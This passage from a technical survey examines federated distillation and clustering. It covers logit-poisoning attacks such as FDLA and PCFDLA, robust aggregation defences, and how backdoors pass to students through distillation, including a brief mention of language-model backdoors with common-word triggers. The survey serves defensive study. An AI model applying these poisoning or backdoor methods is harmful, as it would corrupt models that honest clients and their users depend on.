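The obvious defence is to replace the plain average with a robust rule, but the median and trimmed mean used with FedAvg don't transfer directly. They treat each number separately, so the results may not add up to 1. Roux and colleagues give the example of three clients that predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each column gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 0.9. They conclude that these rules can't be used. That is too strong, because a server could rescale the result, though they did not test this.

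They tested two existing rules that avoid the problem. The **geometric median** is the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions. **Cronus**, a method from 2019, finds the direction in which the predictions vary most. The idea is that attackers who want to shift an average without standing out individually must all shift their predictions the same way, which increases the variation in that direction. As Roux and colleagues describe it, Cronus discards the quarter of the predictions furthest out along that direction, then finds the direction again, repeating this until half remain.

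These calculations are often impractical for models with millions of parameters, but they take little compute when applied to predictions. Computing the geometric median for 100,000 examples with ten classes took 0.15 seconds per round.

Both rules look at one public example at a time. On a single hard example, honest clients disagree and nine attackers voting together don't look unusual. **ExpGuard**, which Roux and colleagues propose, judges each client on the whole public dataset and remembers the result. In each round, the server gives client $i$ an outlier score $\sigma_i$ based on all its predictions and updates the client's weight:

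$$p_i^{\,t+1}=p_i^{\,t}\,e^{-\sigma_i}$$

It then takes the weighted average of the predictions. Because the weights multiply from round to round, small differences accumulate. If an honest client scores 0.5 in every round and a malicious one scores 1.5, the honest client has 2.7 times the malicious client's weight after one round, 20 times after three and about 22,000 times after ten. In the best version, the score is the client's distance along the direction of greatest variation, which is the direction Cronus uses for filtering.

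The resulting accuracy on CINIC-10, in percent, was:

| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Loss-maximisation | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| Class-prior | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

In every case, ExpGuard with filtering came within three points of the 80.2 percent accuracy reached without an attack. On Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures of clothes with noisy labels, the loss-maximisation attack lowered accuracy from 69.0 to 40.3 percent with a plain average but only to 68.3 percent with ExpGuard. ExpGuard recovered less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The same attack lowered accuracy there from 66.8 to 41.8 percent with a plain average and to 57.2 percent with ExpGuard. Each figure averages only two runs.

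It is unclear whether ExpGuard's gains come from remembering past rounds. Roux and colleagues' CINIC-10 figures don't support their claim that ExpGuard improves every rule they combined it with. With scores based on the geometric median, ExpGuard reached 73.8 percent under the loss-maximisation attack and 71.9 percent under the class-prior attack, close to what the geometric median achieved alone. With scores based on the plain average, it reached 53.0 and 45.8 percent, no better than the plain average alone. Only the filtering score brought a large gain, and they did not test that score without the memory.

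The memory also requires clients that return under the same identity. A group of hospitals would meet this requirement, but a server that picks a few hundred phones out of millions may rarely pick the same phone twice. Like most robust rules for FedAvg, ExpGuard is also incompatible with the usual form of secure aggregation.

Roux and colleagues also tested less conspicuous versions of their two attacks. These lowered accuracy with ExpGuard and filtering to 73.3 and 72.9 percent on CINIC-10, and to 49.3 and 46.4 percent on CIFAR-100. The plain average did slightly better than ExpGuard against these versions. But an operator doesn't know which attack to expect, so it makes sense to compare worst cases. On CINIC-10, the worst-case accuracy was 72.9 percent for ExpGuard with filtering and 45.9 percent for the plain average.

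### When honest clients disagree

All these experiments split the private data evenly among clients, so every honest client learned from the same distribution. Roux and colleagues chose this split because heterogeneous data causes serious problems even without attackers. But personalised learning is meant for clients whose data differ, so it matters how much of the result holds for them.

The bound still holds when honest clients disagree, because its derivation doesn't assume that they agree. It limits how far attackers can move the target from the honest mean. But when clients differ, the honest mean may be a poor target even without an attack, as in the truck example.

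Disagreement among honest clients also makes the answer easier to change. Suppose three honest clients all know trucks, and each gives a picture of a truck a probability of 0.90 for "truck" and 0.05 for "cat". The margin is 0.85, and attackers promoting "cat" need to be about 46 percent of all clients. If one of the three has never seen a truck and gives 0.02 for "truck" and 0.70 for "cat", the honest means become 0.61 and 0.27. The margin falls to 0.34, and attackers need to be only 26 percent of all clients.

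Differences between clients' data weaken defences more than they weaken the bound. ExpGuard lowers the weight of clients whose predictions differ from the rest. In the original truck example, the client that differs is the only one that is right. If its data stays unusual, it will receive a high outlier score in every round, and its weight will shrink exponentially, just as an attacker's would. Roux and colleagues report no test of this.

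Their work also shows that suitable public data can be hard to find. For CIFAR-100 they tried two other image collections, but neither gave good accuracy, probably because the pictures differed too much from the clients' own. They then used the private training images as the public dataset, which they admit isn't realistic. This is a useful correction to the finding that clients classifying clothing learned equally well from pictures of digits.

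### Raw scores instead of probabilities

Many distillation systems exchange logits instead. A logit can be any number, so one attacker can move the average as far as it likes, as in FedAvg. Suppose nine honest clients give a photograph the scores 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, as in the earlier example, and one attacker sends 0, 0 and 100. The averages are 5.4, 2.7 and 10, so the combined prediction is "truck". If each client had sent probabilities, the same attacker could have raised the average for "truck" only to about 0.10, and "cat" would still have had 0.86.

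A server can restore the limit by converting each client's scores to probabilities before averaging them. Any softmax temperature works, so clients can still convey which wrong answers are nearly right. Converting the scores after averaging doesn't help, because the poisoned scores have already skewed the average. In the example, the softmax of the averaged scores 5.4, 2.7 and 10 gives "truck" a probability of 99 percent.

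Published attacks on logits differ in whether they exploit this freedom. In *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed **FDLA**, in which a malicious client rearranges its own scores so that the class it considers most likely gets the lowest score and the second most likely gets the highest. The attack only reorders scores that the client's model produced, so the damage doesn't come from their size. The tests used 50 clients with moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 1) and two systems. In FD, clients exchange average scores for each class. In FedCache, which is designed for personalised models, they exchange scores for individual examples.

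With FD on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, average accuracy fell from 78.7 to 58.2 percent when 30 percent of the clients were malicious. This looks like a severe attack, but the average includes the attackers' own models. If the honest clients had lost nothing at all and the attackers' models had merely guessed among the ten digits, the average would have been

$$0.7\times78.7+0.3\times10=58.1$$

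The published figure could therefore occur even if the attack harmed only the attackers. Sending only zeros lowered the average further, to 55.4 percent.

The same group then reported accuracy for honest clients separately. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, ran FDLA again on three datasets, and in their main results it never cost honest clients more than about 1.5 percentage points. In several cases those clients did slightly better than without an attack. Their new attack, **PCFDLA**, did much more harm. A malicious client discards its real scores and sends a preset positive value for a plausible wrong class and the corresponding negative value for every other class, including the right one. No list of probabilities could contain such values. The honest clients' accuracy, in percent, was:

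| System and data | No attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD, SVHN | 66.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 43.8 |
| FD, CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 45.2 | 41.2 |
| FD, CINIC-10 | 53.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 32.1 |
| FedCache, SVHN | 44.3 | 33.6 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| FedCache, CIFAR-10 | 53.0 | 39.8 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| FedCache, CINIC-10 | 49.4 | 36.1 | 34.8 | 28.0 |

With five malicious clients out of 50, FedCache's honest clients lost between 11 and 13 points. The damage grew with the preset value, as expected when nothing limits what a client can send. Individual figures are somewhat uncertain. On SVHN with FD, the attack did more harm when 20 percent of clients were malicious than when 30 percent were, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs, and the tables give no measure of that variation. The baseline for FD on SVHN was also 12 points lower than in the group's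 earlier paper.

PCFDLA is easy to recognise from the scores an attacker sends to the server, because they differ only in sign. A server that accepted only valid probabilities would reject them without any statistical test. Tang and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the attackers' models looked much like those of honest clients, but in these systems the server never receives the models.

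In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024) study a third attack and a defence against it. They observe that a row of scores contains both a model's answer and information about which classes the model treats as similar. Reversing the signs would change the answer but leave similar classes with similar scores. Their attack therefore first rearranges the scores to destroy both kinds of information, then multiplies them by a constant greater than 1. The first stage would also work with probabilities, but the second relies on the server accepting scores of any size.

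They tested it only on MNIST, with three distillation systems, and report the results as charts. In all three systems, with 30 percent of the clients malicious, the two-stage attack lowered accuracy more than swapping training labels or adding noise did. DS-FL, which sharpens the averaged predictions, largely withstood the attack at 10 and 20 percent but not at 30. FedDF was the most resistant, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its use of the softmax and to distillation on the server. In their outline, however, FedDF applies the softmax only after averaging. The server also computes the predictions itself from models that clients upload, so it is unclear how a client could have rearranged those predictions.

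Their defence runs on the server, which averages each client's scores for each class and groups the clients by these averages. The server assumes that the largest group is honest and weights each client by how closely its scores point in the same direction as that group's centre. When 30 percent of the clients were malicious, the defence restored accuracy to nearly its level without an attack.

Yu and colleagues argue that the weight of a harmful client tends to zero, but this depends on a temperature setting $T$. The weights are a softmax of directional similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, so a client pointing exactly the right way gets at most $e^{2/T}$ times the weight of one pointing exactly the wrong way. At $T=1$ that is only 7.4 times, which a malicious client could offset by sending larger scores if nothing else limits their size. At $T=0.1$ it is nearly 500 million times, but then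 honest clients that differ from the majority also get very little weight. Limiting the size of the scores first would make the defence less dependent on the weights.

### Letting each client choose its teachers

Every defence so far produces one set of combined predictions for everyone, so an attack that gets through reaches every client. Systems such as KT-pFL instead give each client its own teacher, so a client's risk depends on the total weight that malicious clients carry in that teacher. This weight replaces $\alpha$ in the rules above. A client whose teacher gives them 5 percent of the weight is fairly safe even if they make up 40 percent of the participants. But KT-pFL learns its weights from the predictions that clients send, so malicious clients can influence their own weight.

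**SVAFD**, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses personal teachers as a defence. Each client calculates its average scores for every class in its own data and hashes them with a function that gives similar inputs similar hashes. Clients exchange these hashes, and each one picks the clients whose hashes are closest to its own. Only those clients contribute to its teacher.

SVAFD doesn't require an honest majority, because each client compares the others with its own model, which it has reason to trust. FLTrust works on the same principle, but SVAFD doesn't require anyone to collect a dataset for the comparison. It also lets a client with unusual data look for similar clients instead of being measured against the majority.

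To inspect contributions while keeping them private, SVAFD screens only the hashed averages. Each client then splits its predictions into $K$ pieces, mixes in $T$ random ones, and sends coded shares to the other members of the group. Each member combines the shares it receives, and the server decodes only the combined result. Up to $T$ members can pool what they have without learning anything useful about another client's predictions. For a weighted average, the server needs $K+T$ replies. In a group of 40 with $K=10$ and $T=20$, it needs 30, so ten members can drop out. The server must also prove that it combined the predictions correctly, which guards against a malicious server as well as malicious clients.

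Wen and colleagues tested SVAFD with 100 clients, three network sizes, moderately uneven data and four distillation systems, including FedMD and FedCache. Between 40 and 60 percent of the clients were malicious. Averaged over the systems, SVAFD improved accuracy by 3.1 to 29.2 percent, depending on which of the eight attacks was used. On SVHN with 60 percent of clients malicious, most attacks succeeded less than 20 percent of the time by the end of training. They succeeded more often early on, when the clients' models were still poor and the scores of honest and malicious clients were harder to tell apart. The cryptography took milliseconds for clients and under two seconds for a server with 1,300 clients.

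The main weakness is that Wen and colleagues' threat model lets malicious clients send any predictions but requires them to report their class averages honestly. Since clients choose their teachers by those averages, the results don't show what happens when an attacker lies about them. Choosing similar teachers also gives up some of the benefit of collaboration. A client trained only on cats and dogs will tend to pick clients with similar data, and may miss one that could teach it about trucks.

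## Server-side ensembles of uploaded models

A server can also distil without asking clients for predictions. If clients upload whole models, as in FedAvg, the server can run those models itself on examples it chooses. This can produce a better common model, but it lets a malicious client influence the result through both its model's parameters and its model's predictions.

### Averaging first, then distilling

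Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, proposed **FedDF**, which adds a distillation step to FedAvg. A round works as follows:

1. The chosen clients train the common model on their own data and upload the results.
2. The server averages the uploaded models' parameters, weighted by each client's amount of data.
3. The server runs every uploaded model on a batch of unlabelled examples and averages their logits for each example.
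4. The server trains the averaged model to reproduce these combined predictions, repeating steps 3 and 4 over many batches.

The uploaded models form an ensemble, which acts as the teacher. If $z_k(x)$ stands for the logits of model $k$ on example $x$, and $z(x;w)$ for those of the student with parameters $w$, the student minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k(x)\Big)\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x;w)\big)\right)$$

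where $K$ is the number of uploaded models. Traffic is the same as for FedAvg and clients do no extra work. But the server must see each model separately, which rules out secure aggregation.

The extra step helps because averaging parameters can lose some of what the separate models have learned, even when their averaged predictions are good. Lin and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of which took part in each round. With very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), FedAvg needed 325 rounds to reach 75 percent accuracy and FedDF needed 39. After 100 rounds, FedDF reached 71.4 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for FedAvg on the same network and 68.4 percent for FedAvg on a version better suited to uneven data.

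The unlabelled examples need not resemble the clients' data closely. For CIFAR-10, the server used pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Images from a generator trained beforehand worked about as well, but random noise did much worse. However, the method as tested needed some labelled data, because the server used labelled validation images, held back from the original training data, to decide when to stop distilling.

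FedDF can also combine models with different architectures. The server keeps one student per architecture and initialises it with the average of the uploaded models that share that architecture. Each student then learns from the logits of all the uploaded models, so clients with a small network can learn from clients with a large one. However, all clients with the same architecture still receive the same model.

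### Two routes into the student

A malicious client's parameters enter the average from which the student starts. With very uneven data, the student reached 71.8 percent accuracy when it started from the new average and 62.9 percent when it started from the previous round's model, so distillation doesn't erase what the average contained.

The client's model also helps teach the student. The client can't choose its predictions directly, but it can upload a model that produces logits of any size. FedDF averages the logits before applying the softmax, so the softmax doesn't limit how far one model can shift the average.

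When clients use several architectures, a malicious client's parameters affect only the student with the same architecture, while its predictions affect all the students. The effect of the parameters can also be more concentrated, because the server averages them only with those of models that share the architecture. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, 21 clients shared three architectures and about eight took part per round, so the server combined fewer than three models per architecture on average.

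Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *FedRAD*, ran experiments that separate the two routes. They used MNIST and 30 clients, ten of them malicious or faulty. Faulty clients added heavy random noise to their parameters, while malicious clients trained normally after relabelling every image as 0. The table shows accuracy in percent after 30 rounds, first for IID data and then for a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1:

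| Method | No attack | Ten noisy clients | Ten mislabelling clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 94.8 / 90.9 | 10.0 / 9.9 | 82.7 / 61.9 |
| FedDF | 94.6 / 90.8 | 9.9 / 10.3 | 34.8 / 38.5 |
| FedDF with median logits | 94.6 / 90.8 | 19.0 / 9.9 | 91.7 / 83.3 |
| FedRAD | 94.7 / 90.6 | 94.6 / 87.4 | 94.1 / 86.9 |

Mislabelling did more damage to FedDF than to FedAvg, so distillation added a weakness. The size of the difference is uncertain because FedDF's results under this attack varied by around 30 points between runs. A related method that converts each model's logits to probabilities before averaging them did better, with 69.6 and 70.5 percent, but it differs from FedDF in other ways.

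Replacing the average logits with their median largely stopped attacks made through predictions. In the earlier example, where an attacker sent a score of 100 for "truck", the median scores are still the honest clients' 6, 3 and 0. But the median did little against noisy clients, because they had already ruined the averaged model from which the student started.

**FedRAD** protects both routes. For each unlabelled image and each class, the server notes which client's model gave the median logit. If client $k$ does so $c_k$ times and holds $n_k$ examples, its weight in the parameter average is

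$$\frac{n_k\,c_k}{\sum_j n_j\,c_j}$$

The student then learns from the median logits. Noisy models almost never give the median, so their weight is close to zero. Mislabelling clients gave the median less often than honest clients but more often than noisy models.

This scoring needs realistic examples. When the server used random noise instead of images, FedRAD still resisted noisy clients, but mislabelling clients reduced its accuracy on IID data to 9.8 percent. A client with unusual data may also give the median less often and lose weight. This had little effect on average accuracy on MNIST, where FedRAD came within half a point of FedAvg when there was no attack. Sturluson and colleagues did not test backdoors, but a backdoored model that classifies ordinary images much as the others do would probably keep a normal weight.

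### When a backdoor passes to the student

A well-hidden backdoor barely changes a teacher's outputs on ordinary images, so a student that starts clean and is trained only on such images should have almost nothing to learn the backdoor from.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested this with ten kinds of backdoor, each planted in a separate CIFAR-10 teacher. None passed to the student when it learned from 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. They then tried three methods that don't use the original kind of data. Two generate images during distillation, and one uses patches cut from a single unrelated picture. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten backdoors passed to the student with attack success rates above 90 percent.

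Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The generators search for images on which teacher and student disagree, and these include images resembling those with a trigger. A generator can therefore recreate something like the trigger without anyone supplying it. The patches involve no generator, so in that case the teacher's probabilities on odd images must have conveyed the backdoor, much as Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s from predictions about other digits.

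They also propose that the server check for suspicious images by shuffling channels in the teacher's last layers, which tends to spoil the teacher's predictions on clean images but not on triggered ones. The resulting score separated the two kinds with an area under the curve of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. Some of the generated images scored like triggered ones.

Language models show a similar pattern. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) report in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that earlier backdoors mostly failed to pass to students because their triggers rarely occur in normal text, but that backdoors with triggers made of common words can pass.

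These results apply only partly to FedDF. Its generator is fixed before training, so the uploaded models can't influence it to produce a trigger. Distilling on images from another dataset could still transfer a backdoor to the student, though the honest teachers' predictions would dilute it. The larger concern is that FedDF's student starts from the averaged parameters. If these already contain a backdoor, distilling on clean images may do little to remove it, because the student and its teachers already largely agree on those images.

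### Poisoned distillation data

A student can acquire a backdoor even if every teacher is clean. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, poisoned the distillation data with images that carried a trigger. The clean teacher already assigned these images to the attacker's chosen class, so the student learned to associate the trigger with that class. The resulting backdoor was strong, and the student remained competitive on clean images.

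In FedDF, this attack requires control over the server's data. The attacker could be the publisher of the public dataset, someone who can alter it before the server downloads it, or the supplier of a pretrained generator. A malicious client can't carry out the attack unless the system lets clients contribute public examples. But one compromised supplier can affect every client that receives a student trained on the data. Screening the clients doesn't help because their models behave correctly, so the operator has to check the origin and contents of the data.

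### Distillation as a defence

If backdoors often fail to pass through distillation, a server could use it to clean a model. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, combined this idea with two ways of screening clients. **DROP** works in four steps:

1. The server sorts the uploaded models into two groups by the distance between their parameters and treats the smaller group as suspect.
2. It raises the penalty score of each suspect client and lowers the scores of the others, but never below zero. It excludes clients whose score is positive.
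3. It averages the remaining models.
4. It trains a copy of the model to match the remaining clients' average logits on images from a generator. A small set of clean images from the clients' distribution gives the generator its starting point.

The penalty scores address rounds in which attackers happen to be the majority. If 40 percent of a large population is malicious and the server draws 20 clients, at least half of them are malicious in about 24 percent of rounds. In those rounds, the smaller group may be the honest one.

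In the attack, malicious clients put a trigger on some images of one class, such as planes, and labelled them as another, such as horses. Syros and colleagues varied how many images each attacker poisoned, since a smaller number makes its model harder to distinguish. On CIFAR-10 they used 50 clients, half of them chosen in each round, and made 20 percent malicious. With IID data, accuracy and attack success rate, in percent, were:

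| Defence | Accuracy, 1.25% poisoned | Attack success, 1.25% | Accuracy, 2.5% poisoned | Attack success, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 85.5 | 87.3 | 96.6 |
| Median | 87.5 | 95.3 | 87.3 | 96.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 97.5 |
| FLTrust | 87.9 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| FLAME | 84.9 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 96.8 |
| DROP without distillation | 87.5 | 91.3 | 87.1 | 0.1 |
| DROP | 76.1 | 1.3 | 76.5 | 1.1 |

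With 2.5 percent poisoned data, screening alone stopped the attack, and distillation lowered accuracy by more than ten points without any benefit. With 1.25 percent, screening failed and distillation stopped the attack. DROP also performed consistently across ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length that Syros and colleagues chose because the attack worked well on an undefended system. The attack's success rate against DROP averaged 1.93 percent, but accuracy ranged from 62.6 to 80.5 percent.

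The protection disappeared when clients' CIFAR-10 data differed. With 1.25 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 88.7 percent of the time at a Dirichlet parameter of 1 and 93.0 percent at 10. It still succeeded 80.6 percent of the time at 100, where clients' data distributions are nearly identical. The IID result is hard to rely on when such a small difference in the data changes the outcome so much. On EMNIST, the attack succeeded 16.5 percent of the time at a parameter of 1 and less than 5 percent at 10 and 100.

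Syros and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is a harder task. Alternatively, DROP's generator may recreate the trigger, because it learns from the uploaded models' outputs, as the generators did in the tests by Hong and colleagues.

### Querying the ensemble directly

The server could also query the clients' models for each prediction instead of training a student. Lin and colleagues considered this impractical for large numbers of clients, but it suits a small group of organisations that want to keep their models private. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies how to protect such a system when up to $f$ of $n$ clients return false probabilities. It requires $f<n/2$, but the malicious clients can change between queries, so the server can't rely on reputations.

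When the server keeps the uploaded models as an ensemble instead of averaging them, a backdoor cannot spread through averaged parameters. A trigger changes only the predictions of models that contain the backdoor, and models from honest clients can outvote them if they did not acquire the backdoor in earlier joint training.

A robust average close to the honest one can still give a different answer when two classes are nearly tied. The guarantee by Dhasade and colleagues therefore depends on the margin between the top two classes in the average that all clients would have given without corruption. Let $\sigma$ measure disagreement, as the largest standard deviation of the clients' uncorrupted probabilities for any class. If the server uses a trimmed mean, attackers can change the answer on at most the share of queries for which

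$$\text{margin}<2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa n}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)\sigma,\qquad \kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

With 17 clients, four of them malicious, the right-hand side is about $5.6\,\sigma$. Since a margin can't exceed 1, the trimmed mean's guarantee covers only queries with $\sigma$ below 0.18. In the truck example, where only one of three clients could recognise trucks, $\sigma$ was about 0.41, well above that limit. A plain average of probabilities also has a guarantee, because four of 17 clients can change a margin by at most 2 × 4/17 = 0.47. The trimmed mean's guarantee is therefore stronger only when clients nearly agree, with $\sigma$ below about 0.084. Neither guarantee implies that the uncorrupted answer was right.

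Their second method, **DeepSet-TM**, learns how to combine the clients' answers. One small neural network processes each client's probabilities, the server takes a trimmed mean of the outputs, and a second network turns the result into a prediction. The server trains both networks on labelled data while simulating malicious clients, whose answers it adjusts to do as much harm as possible. During training, it uses a plain average instead of the trimmed mean to keep the computation manageable.

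Dhasade and colleagues tested six attacks on a group of 17 clients with uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), four of them malicious. Under the worst attack, DeepSet-TM's accuracy was 48.2 percent on CIFAR-10, 49.6 percent on CIFAR-100 and 77.5 percent on AG-News, a set of news articles. The best simple rule reached 27.8, 44.9 and 55.3 percent, respectively.

The comparison favours DeepSet-TM because the server trained it on labelled examples that the simple rules don't use, amounting to 10 percent of the original training data. Its largest gains also came against an attack that searches step by step for the most harmful answers, much like the one simulated in training. Against the class-prior attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 59.4 percent, compared with 59.7 percent for the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-100, making the data more uneven by lowering the Dirichlet parameter to 0.3 reduced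 worst-case accuracy to 38.6 percent for DeepSet-TM and 32.5 percent for the trimmed mean.

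## How a server sorts clients into clusters

The guarantees for ensembles weaken when honest clients disagree. Clustering reduces this disagreement by training a separate model for each group of similar clients. If 30 households want 18 degrees in the evening and 10 want 22, a single heating model learns the average of 19, but two models can learn 18 and 22.

Any such method has to assume something about how clients are related. In *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*, Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021) consider clients that see the same kinds of input but may label them in arbitrarily different ways. They prove that, in the worst case, collaboration then reduces the labelled data a client needs by at most a constant factor, however many others take part. Clustering assumes that clients fall into groups and that one model suits everyone in a group. The server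 can't look at the data, so it has to infer these groups from clients' updates, their losses or a summary of their data.

### Splitting clients that pull in opposite directions

Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, begin with ordinary FedAvg and split the clients only if one model can't suit them all. Their method, **CFL**, relies on the fact that the clients' average update is close to zero once FedAvg stops improving. Suppose there are two groups, with shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the data and gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. Then

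$$a_1g_1+a_2g_2=0$$

When training converges on a single model for two groups of clients, either both groups' gradients are zero and the model suits everyone, or the gradients point in opposite directions and cancel out. For example, a heating model can settle at 19 degrees because 30 households each pull it down by one degree and 10 each pull it up by three.

The server compares the directions of two updates by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

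$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}$$

CFL works as follows:

1. Clients train one model until their average update is shorter than a threshold $\varepsilon_1$.
2. The server checks the longest individual update. If it is shorter than a second threshold $\varepsilon_2$, the model suits everyone and the server leaves the group intact.
3. Otherwise, the server divides the clients into two groups so that the highest cosine between clients in different groups is as low as possible. It does this by joining the most similar pairs first and stopping when two groups remain.
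4. Each group continues training from the common model, and the server later applies the same test to each group.

Clients with different data don't necessarily need different models. When Sattler and colleagues gave one client the digits 0 to 4 and another the digits 5 to 9, both clients' updates shrank towards zero, because one model can learn all ten digits. Putting these clients in separate clusters would only have stopped them from learning from each other. But when two clients labelled the same digits differently, the larger update stayed large and even grew.

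### A worked split

Suppose FedAvg has stopped improving and four clients with equal amounts of data send these updates to a model with two parameters:

$$A=(4,3),\quad B=(4,-3),\quad C=(-4,3),\quad D=(-4,-3)$$

The average is (0, 0), which meets the first condition. Each update has length 5, which meets the second if $\varepsilon_2$ is below 5. The cosine for A and B is

$$\frac{4\times4+3\times(-3)}{5\times5}=\frac{7}{25}=0.28$$

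and the full set is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −1 |
| B | 0.28 | 1 | −1 | −0.28 |
| C | −0.28 | −1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| D | −1 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 1 |

The server groups A with B and C with D, so the highest cosine between the two groups is −0.28. Any other split would separate A from B or C from D, raising the highest cosine to 0.28. The average update of A and B is (4, 0), so once they have their own model, it starts to improve again.

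A last check guards against splits caused by noise. Let $\gamma$ be the largest error in any client's update, relative to the length of the update it would send if it had unlimited data. Sattler and colleagues prove that the split keeps clients with the same distribution together if

$$\gamma<\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{\text{cross}}}{2}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{cross}}$ is the highest cosine between the groups. Here the limit is $\sqrt{1.28/2}=0.8$. If A and B are noisy versions of (4, 0), and C and D of (−4, 0), each is off by 3, so $\gamma$ is 0.75 and the split is safe. In practice, the server can't measure $\gamma$, and the operator has to assume a value. How much data this takes depends on the task. With 20 clients in four groups, updates separated the groups correctly with as few as 20 images per client on MNIST but needed about 500 on CIFAR-10.

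### Sorting everyone in one step

Briggs, Fan and Andras (2020), in *Federated learning with hierarchical clustering of local updates*, proposed **FL+HC**, which also compares updates but forms all the clusters at once. After a few rounds of joint training, every client trains the current model and sends its update. The server starts with each client in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. Each cluster then trains separately, and the server never revises the clusters.

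The threshold determines how many clusters there are. In the worked example, A and B are 6 apart, as are C and D, while A and C are 8 apart and A and D are 10 apart. A threshold of 7 gives the same two clusters as before. A threshold of 5 puts every client in its own cluster, and a threshold of 11 puts them all in one.

In experiments by Briggs and colleagues, the best distance measure depended on how the clients' data differed. They counted how many of 100 clients reached 99 percent accuracy on MNIST. When groups of clients had different pairs of labels swapped, up to 79 clients reached that accuracy with cosine distance and up to 59 with Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between parameters. When each client had only two digits, the best results were 56 clients with cosine and 92 with Manhattan. But Manhattan distance also split clients with IID data, which lowered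 their accuracy. An operator who can't see the data has little basis for choosing between the two measures.

### Letting clients choose

Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, let clients sort themselves. In their Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm, or **IFCA**, the server keeps $k$ models, and each round has four steps:

1. The server sends all $k$ models to the selected clients.
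2. Each client computes the loss of every model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest loss.
3. The client trains that model and returns it with the number of the chosen cluster.
4. The server averages the models returned for each cluster.

Clients choose a cluster again each time they take part, so they can correct earlier mistakes, but they have to download more data. With the 11-million-parameter network from the earlier traffic calculation and $k=4$, each client receives 176 megabytes per round instead of 44.

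IFCA can fail if the models start in the wrong place. Suppose the households choose between heating models that start at 10 and 15 degrees. Both groups choose the second, because 15 is closer to both 18 and 22. That model settles between 18 and 22, and no household ever trains the other one.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that IFCA gets close to the right models under these conditions:

- Each model starts close to the best model for a different cluster. For linear models, it must be within a quarter of the smallest distance between any two clusters' best models. The households' preferences are 4 degrees apart, so by this standard the models should start within one degree of 18 and 22.
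- The clusters' best models are far enough apart for clients to tell them apart despite noise.
- Each client has enough data to recognise its model, and no cluster is too small.
- The loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single minimum.
- All clients take part in every round and use fresh data each time.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since models starting at 15 and 25 degrees would also attract the right households. Neural networks violate the condition on the loss, so the proof doesn't cover them. Ghosh and colleagues tested linear models from random starting parameters and counted a trial as successful if at least one of ten starts worked. They could recognise success because they knew the true parameters, but an operator wouldn't know them. A variant in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) first groups clients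 by similarity, so its clusters aren't purely random.

### Comparing data before training

Choosing $k$ for IFCA may mean repeating the whole training with several values. *Efficient Distribution Similarity Identification in Clustered Federated Learning via Principal Angles* (Vahidian, Morafah and colleagues, 2022) introduces **PACFL**, which instead sorts clients before training begins. Each client treats its images as lists of pixel values and computes the few directions that best describe them, known as the leading singular vectors. It sends two to five of these vectors to the server, once.

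The server measures the angle between the subspaces that two clients' vectors span. If each client sends one vector of length 1, say $u$ and $v$, the angle is

$$\theta=\arccos|u\cdot v|$$

The angle is 0 degrees if the vectors lie along the same line and 90 if they are perpendicular. With several vectors per client, the server uses the smallest angle between the subspaces or adds up the angles between corresponding vectors. It then merges clients as in FL+HC, up to a threshold $\beta$. A new client can send its vectors later and join a cluster without changing the other clients' clusters.

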